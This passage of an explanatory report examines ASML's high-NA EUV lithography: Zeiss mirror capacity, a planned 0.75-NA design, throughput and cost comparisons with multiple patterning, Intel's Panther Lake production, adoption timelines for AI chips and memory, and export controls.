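The first images came from a different machine, a prototype that ASML had kept in Veldhoven for the laboratory it runs with imec. In spring 2024, ASML used it to print lines with a half-pitch of 10 nm, a resolution that only small experimental tools had reached before. ASML soon reached 8 nm. SemiWiki's *Smaller, faster transistors at unprecedented speed* quotes ASML's Martin van den Brink as saying that the result was "not perfect data" but showed the progress. The images showed that the optics could achieve the resolution their designers had promised, but not yet that the machine could do so reliably on wafer after wafer.

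ASML and imec opened their high-NA EUV lithography lab on 3 June 2024, after preparations that began in 2018. It houses the scanner alongside the other equipment a chipmaker needs to develop a process, such as inspection instruments and a machine that coats wafers with resist and develops them (ASML, 2024). Chipmakers and suppliers of resists and masks could use the lab before the chipmakers' own machines were ready. At the time, ASML expected volume production to begin in 2025 or 2026 (*ASML and imec open high-NA EUV lithography lab*, 2024). Intel now uses high-NA in production.

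### Zeiss's capacity

Kaumanns and colleagues counted five high-NA systems shipped from Zeiss to ASML by June 2024, and Chen (2025), in *SEMICON Taiwan 2025*, reported ten by September 2025. Zeiss therefore shipped about four a year between those dates. It delivered roughly 50 optical systems a year for 0.33-NA machines over the two years to June 2024.

The number is low partly because few chipmakers were ready to buy, but the production time also makes it hard to increase output. If a mirror takes a year to make, producing four systems a year with six projection mirrors each requires about 24 mirrors in progress at any moment. Producing 20 systems a year would require about 120, and each mirror must be measured repeatedly on a measuring machine.

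ASML's 2025 annual report names Carl Zeiss SMT's capacity as a limit on output of its lithography machines in general, so the shortage also affects the 0.33-NA machines that print most of today's advanced chips. *Zeiss races to break ASML's EUV optics bottleneck* (Li, 2026) links the expansion in Oberkochen to the boom in AI chips. Even if Zeiss started making large mirrors in the new building in July 2026, when James reported its opening, they would not be ready before about mid-2027.

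### An aperture of 0.75

In 2021 Gräupner and colleagues ended their outlook with the question of an even higher NA. They wrote that basic ideas existed and many problems remained, but "in 2030 we will know". ASML and Zeiss have now published a design study for the planned 0.75-NA optics in the *Journal of Micro/Nanopatterning, Materials, and Metrology*. A Chinese news report, 快科技's *ASML官宣最强光刻机接班人！Hyper NA EUV光刻机蓝图公布* (October 2026), summarises it. The machine would use the present light source and be only slightly larger than today's. The study also states that Zeiss can already make mirrors of the necessary accuracy.

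That last point matters most for the cost, because high-NA needed a new measuring machine as well as new mirrors. ASML also wants to reuse the EXE platform, according to Malik's report on a talk by ASML's Jos Benschop.

Others expect the step to an NA of 0.75 to be harder. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026), which proposes a different design, argues that conventional optics will need more mirrors at that NA. If each mirror reflects 70% of the light, two extra mirrors would roughly halve the light reaching the wafer.

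The angles at the mask also grow, which *Mask-side Hyper-NA EUV imaging on the SHARP microscope* lists among the difficulties. Kaumanns and colleagues give a tilt of 5.4 degrees for the present high-NA optics. With the same tilt and reduction factors of four and eight, the steepest ray would strike the mask at about 12.5 degrees, beyond the multilayer's limit of about 11. The designers would have to either shrink the image more across the scan, which would narrow the field on a 6-inch mask, or find a coating that accepts wider angles.

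Polarisation, the direction in which the light wave oscillates, becomes a problem too. Two beams interfere fully only if they oscillate in the same direction. Light that oscillates parallel to the printed lines always meets this condition. For the other half of the light, the directions diverge as the beams come in at steeper angles. With unpolarised light, the contrast of the finest lines is at best

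contrast = 1 − NA²

This gives 89% for an NA of 0.33, 70% for 0.55 and only 44% for 0.75. At 0.75 the two beams meet almost at a right angle, and the second half of the light contributes practically nothing useful. Kurt Ronse of imec, quoted in SemiWiki's *ASML aims for hyper NA EUV shrinking chip limits*, expects that the machine would need polarisers. These restore the contrast but block light, which makes the machine slower and the chips more expensive.

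Benschop expects the industry to need the larger aperture in the second half of the 2030s, and the machine is about ten years away, according to the paper. ASML has begun research on it but has not committed to building it.

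## When high-NA is worth its cost, and what it means for AI chips

A high-NA machine costs about $400 million, roughly twice as much as a standard EUV machine, according to Quartz (2026). A chipmaker that buys one for production is betting on three premises:

1. Some layers of its chips are too fine for a single 0.33-NA exposure.
2. The machine is fast and reliable enough for a factory.
3. One high-NA exposure costs less than the multiple patterning it replaces.

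### Which layers need it

A single 0.33-NA exposure can print pitches down to about 26 nm, and a high-NA exposure down to 16 nm. Between those limits, the alternative to high-NA is multiple patterning. In its simplest form, double patterning, the chipmaker prints every second line, etches those lines into a hard film under the resist, and then prints the lines between them with a second mask.

Each exposure then has to achieve only twice the final pitch, so two exposures at 26 nm can produce lines at 13 nm. Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023) pointed out in *ASML Dilemma*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that this is finer than high-NA manages in one exposure. Imec also concedes that 0.33-NA machines can make 20 nm features if the chipmaker uses several masks. A fine layer therefore justifies buying a high-NA machine only if multiple patterning would take too long, ruin too many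 chips or cost too much.

Few layers are this fine. Patel and Koch (2025) estimate in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share* that high-NA would save money on about three metal layers of Intel's upcoming 14A process, which has on the order of 100 layers. Intel has said it could make 14A without high-NA.

### Speed and reliability

Greet Storms, ASML's head of high-NA product management, gave an update in Taiwan on 1 September 2026. According to 凤凰网's *ASML：High NA EUV累计曝光超135万片晶圆，10台客户系统投运* (2026), four customers were running ten high-NA machines, and ASML was shipping or installing three more. High-NA machines had exposed over 1.35 million wafers. The EXE:5200B, the first model meant for volume production, had reached 135 wafers per hour, and ASML plans to raise that above 180. The machines were available 84% of the time, and ASML expects that to reach 90% by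 the end of 2026 and 93% later.

ASML's 2023 roadmap listed the EXE:5200B at 220 wafers per hour. Much of the gap between that figure and the machine's current specification probably comes from the dose. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* specifies throughput at 50 mJ/cm², while the roadmap's figures are probably for 30 mJ/cm². The roadmap lists an older machine, the NXE:3400C, at 135 wafers per hour, which is its specification for 30 mJ/cm².

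The NXE:3400C also shows roughly how much the extra dose slows a machine. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400C*, it processes 170 wafers per hour at 20 mJ/cm² and 135 at 30, so the extra 10 mJ/cm² raises the time per wafer from 21.2 seconds to 26.7. At that rate, exposure takes up 62% of the time at 30 mJ/cm², and handling the wafers and moving the stages takes up the rest. A machine that divides its time this way would need 1.41 times as long per wafer at 50 mJ/cm² as at 30, so one that processes 220 wafers per hour at 30 would process 156 at 50.

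On this estimate, the EXE:5200B is about 13% short of the roadmap, if Storms's figure is for 50 mJ/cm². For the EXE:5000, the same conversion lowers the roadmap's 150 wafers per hour to 106, close to the 110 that Malik reports. However, ASML has advertised a higher throughput for the EXE:5200B. *ASML ships first high-NA EUV production scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) gave it as 175 wafers per hour when the first machine shipped in July 2025.

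Reliability has not visibly improved. Patel and Koch report that Intel's first two machines were available 85% of the time in early 2025, which was good for such a new system. The September 2026 figure of 84% is only loosely comparable because it covers more machines, some of them recently installed. Still, downtime of about one hour in six is expensive for a $400 million machine.

The number of wafers exposed is weaker evidence of production than it seems. According to Malik, the total was 500,000 in December 2025, so the machines exposed about 100,000 wafers a month after that. Ten machines running at 135 wafers per hour and 84% availability could expose over 800,000 a month. Some of the ten started later or are slower, but most of the capacity did not go into production.

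### The argument over cost

ASML argues that single exposures shorten the time a wafer spends in the factory and reduce defects. It answered critics who called the machines too expensive by saying that every extra pass through a scanner adds another chance of error. Tom's Hardware's *ASML fires back at accusations* connects this reply with Intel's 10 nm process, which failed partly because Intel tried to do without EUV.

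Intel makes the same case from experience. It told a conference in early 2025 that one high-NA exposure could replace three 0.33-NA exposures and more than 40 process steps on a metal layer. On a layer of contact holes, high-NA gave about the same yield as an established multiple-patterning process. Patel and Koch found that impressive, since the first masks for a new process usually do badly. Intel's Mark Phillips argues in *High-NA EUV lithography is more cost-effective than low-NA EUV double patterning* that the machine is worth its cost on the finest layers, provided the chipmaker trusted the machine's schedule enough to plan a process around it.

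TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that makes Nvidia's processors, saw less need to adopt high-NA quickly. According to Techzine, it left high-NA out of two new processes in 2026 because it preferred to make full use of its existing EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* adds that TSMC's engineers had a good idea of how to keep improving their processes without $400 million scanners. TechNews (2026) reported that TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that the company had bought high-NA equipment for research but would not yet use it in volume production.

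SemiAnalysis agrees with TSMC on cost. In 2023 it calculated that double patterning at 0.33 NA would stay cheaper than high-NA until about 2030, because the coarser patterns on each mask need less dose, which lets the scanner run faster. It also noted that ASML had advertised high-NA as cheaper in 2020 but only as less complex from 2021. It correctly predicted that ASML would put the fast stages developed for high-NA into its 0.33-NA machines. According to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, that model shares a module containing faster wafer stages with the EXE series.

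The best independent cost figures come from IBM, which has worked with the high-NA machine in Veldhoven. IBM estimated that one high-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as one 0.33-NA exposure. It also found that a four-mask process, which Intel calls self-aligned litho-etch litho-etch, costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as high-NA. Patel and Koch conclude that high-NA is cost-effective only where it replaces at least three masks. In *Semianalysis upholds its high-NA EUV cost-effectiveness analysis*, van Gerven (2025) notes that ASML and Intel object that this conclusion ignores the value of a simpler process.

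IBM's own figures partly support that objection. If only the exposures cost money, four low-NA exposures would cost 1.6 times as much as one high-NA exposure (4/2.5). IBM's ratio is higher because the four-mask process also needs about twice as many steps overall. Whether high-NA is cheaper than double patterning depends on what the extra steps cost.

### A rough break-even

The scanner's part of the cost is

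scanner cost per exposure = price / (wafers per hour × hours of use)

Suppose a high-NA machine costs $400 million, an NXE:3800E costs $200 million, and each runs for 39,000 hours, or five years at almost 90% availability. *ASML delivers cutting edge new chipmaking tool* gives the NXE:3800E's throughput as 195 wafers per hour at 30 mJ/cm², or 220 after an upgrade. By the conversion above, the upgraded machine would process about 156 wafers per hour at 50 mJ/cm².

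| Dose of the 0.33-NA exposures | High-NA wafers per hour, at 50 mJ/cm² | One high-NA exposure | Two 0.33-NA exposures | Break-even cost of the extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mJ/cm² | 135 | $76 | $66 | $10 |
| 50 mJ/cm² | 180 | $57 | $66 | None: high-NA is $9 cheaper |
| 30 mJ/cm² | 135 | $76 | $47 | $29 |
| 30 mJ/cm² | 180 | $57 | $47 | $10 |

The first two rows compare the machines at the same dose. At 135 wafers per hour, high-NA is cheaper if the second mask and the additional coating, etching, cleaning and inspection cost more than $10 per wafer, which they probably do. At 180 wafers per hour, it is cheaper on scanner time alone. The last two rows follow the SemiAnalysis argument that double patterning needs less dose. At 135 wafers per hour, the extra mask and steps would then have to cost more than $29 per wafer, and it is less clear that they do. But imec needed about 60%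 less dose with high-NA for some contact holes, so 50 mJ/cm² may be too much for some high-NA layers.

In these examples, a high-NA exposure at 135 wafers per hour costs 2.3 to 3.3 times as much as a 0.33-NA exposure, a range that includes IBM's figure of 2.5. At the present availability of 84%, the high-NA exposure would cost nearly $5 more than the table shows. High-NA compares much better with three 0.33-NA exposures, which cost $99 at the higher dose and $70 at the lower. Before counting any extra steps, high-NA is much cheaper at the higher dose and only $6 more expensive at the lower.

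The number of wafers that share a mask also matters. A mask that costs, say, $300,000 adds $10 per wafer over 30,000 wafers and $100 over 3,000. But a large AI processor that needs stitching may require two masks for its high-NA layer too, which would eliminate the saving on masks.

Yield could outweigh all of this. On a wafer worth $20,000, a 0.1% difference in yield is worth $20, twice the break-even in the first row. If double patterning ruins even slightly more chips, ASML is right that scanner cost is the wrong thing to look at. Intel's results don't settle this, since it has so far reported similar yields, not better ones.

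High-NA may also need extra steps of its own. IBM found that a single exposure might leave too large a gap between the facing ends of two metal lines, and suggested correcting this with a directional etch, which would reduce the saving.

### What Panther Lake shows

Intel became the first company to sell high-volume processors made partly with high-NA EUV. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel uses it for some layers of a subset of its Core Ultra Series 3 processors, code-named Panther Lake. Intel makes these processors on its 18A process and has qualified those layers for both high-NA and 0.33-NA machines, with matching yields. In September, Intel and ASML (2026) added that the performance of products with high-NA layers "meets or exceeds" that of comparable layers from 0.33-NA machines.

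This is good evidence that high-NA can work in a real factory, because the layers have to line up with those printed by other machines and the finished chips have to work well enough to sell. Intel also gets extra output from machines it bought mainly for development, which is useful while EUV machines are scarce.

The claim is much weaker evidence that high-NA is worth buying. Intel can print the same layers on 0.33-NA machines, so these layers do not test the resolution that only high-NA has. The processors had already been on sale for months, and those with high-NA layers perform the same, according to HotHardware's *Intel Makes Chipmaking History With High-NA EUV Panther Lake Production*. Intel and ASML have not said how many chips are involved or what a layer costs on each machine. They also gave no numbers when they reported that alignment, throughput and availability met Intel's expectations.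 A laptop processor's dies fit easily into a half field, so Panther Lake provides no evidence about stitching a large AI chip.

### Who plans to use it, and when

Samsung plans to introduce high-NA in volume production of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, by 2028, according to its announcement with ASML (2026). It expects finer resolution to simplify the process. Earlier, in Tom's Hardware's *Samsung rep says High-NA EUV is good for logic fabrication*, Young Seog Kang of Samsung's memory business worried about the cost and thought chipmakers might prefer double patterning. SK hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, reportedly also aims for 2028.

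TSMC intends to start volume production with high-NA in 2030. Tom's Hardware considers TSMC's A10 or A11 process the most likely candidate. In its announcement with ASML, TSMC said it expects later processes to use more high-NA layers, mainly because AI chips will need more complex transistors.

These dates fit the cost comparison fairly well. TSMC already owns many 0.33-NA machines and may not use three exposures where Intel does, so it has less to gain from starting early. By 2030 it can also expect faster and more reliable machines. Plans this far ahead can slip, though. Huang (2026) argues in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that adoption now depends on whether chipmakers can justify the added cost.

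### AI processors and memory

AI processors that TSMC makes before 2030 will not depend on high-NA. Until then, their improvements have to come from 0.33-NA lithography, better transistors, packaging and design. An AI chip made by Intel could use high-NA sooner, since Patel and Koch expect Intel to adopt it for critical layers of 14A even though Intel could make 14A without it.

Memory may benefit earlier. AI processors rely on high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM dies. DRAM suits high-NA well because its dies are small enough for a half field and its dense, repetitive arrays benefit from more uniform holes and lines. ASML says high-NA can meet the imaging needs of up to five future generations of conventional DRAM. Samsung has not said whether the first DRAM it makes with high-NA will go into high-bandwidth memory, so the benefit for AI in 2028 is likely but not certain.

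Cost will probably not hold back the makers of AI chips for long. Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* is a panel discussion from June 2026. In it, Aki Fujimura of the software company D2S called the machine's price extraordinary but obviously worth it, given what customers spend on AI processors. The lithographer Harry Levinson agreed that chips sold in high volumes at high prices can justify expensive masks. Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron was more cautious, saying that an investment that is profitable in today's strong market might not remain so.

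The supply of machines is a tighter limit. In October, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028. Together, these increases would raise capacity by 69%. ASML still expects demand to exceed supply in both years, and customers already want to place orders for 2030, according to *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity* (Shilov, 2026).

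High-NA could ease the shortage. One high-NA machine running at 135 wafers per hour does the work of about 2.6 NXE:3800E machines at the same dose when it replaces triple patterning, and about 1.7 when it replaces double patterning. But Zeiss's capacity limits ASML's output, so if a set of high-NA optics uses as much of that capacity as two or three ordinary sets, switching to high-NA would do little to ease the shortage.

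### Export rules

Chinese chipmakers cannot buy high-NA machines. ASML needs a Dutch export licence for its EUV machines and has never shipped an EUV machine to China, not even a 0.33-NA model. The debate in October 2026 was about older equipment. Bits&Chips covered a report that called for a complete ban on selling China immersion machines, which print with 193 nm light.

Fujimura explained in the panel discussion that a chipmaker without EUV has to consider triple or quadruple patterning to reach 7 nm or below. Chinese makers of AI chips are therefore already at a disadvantage, regardless of high-NA. High-NA will add to that disadvantage only when their competitors use it to make AI processors or memory in volume.
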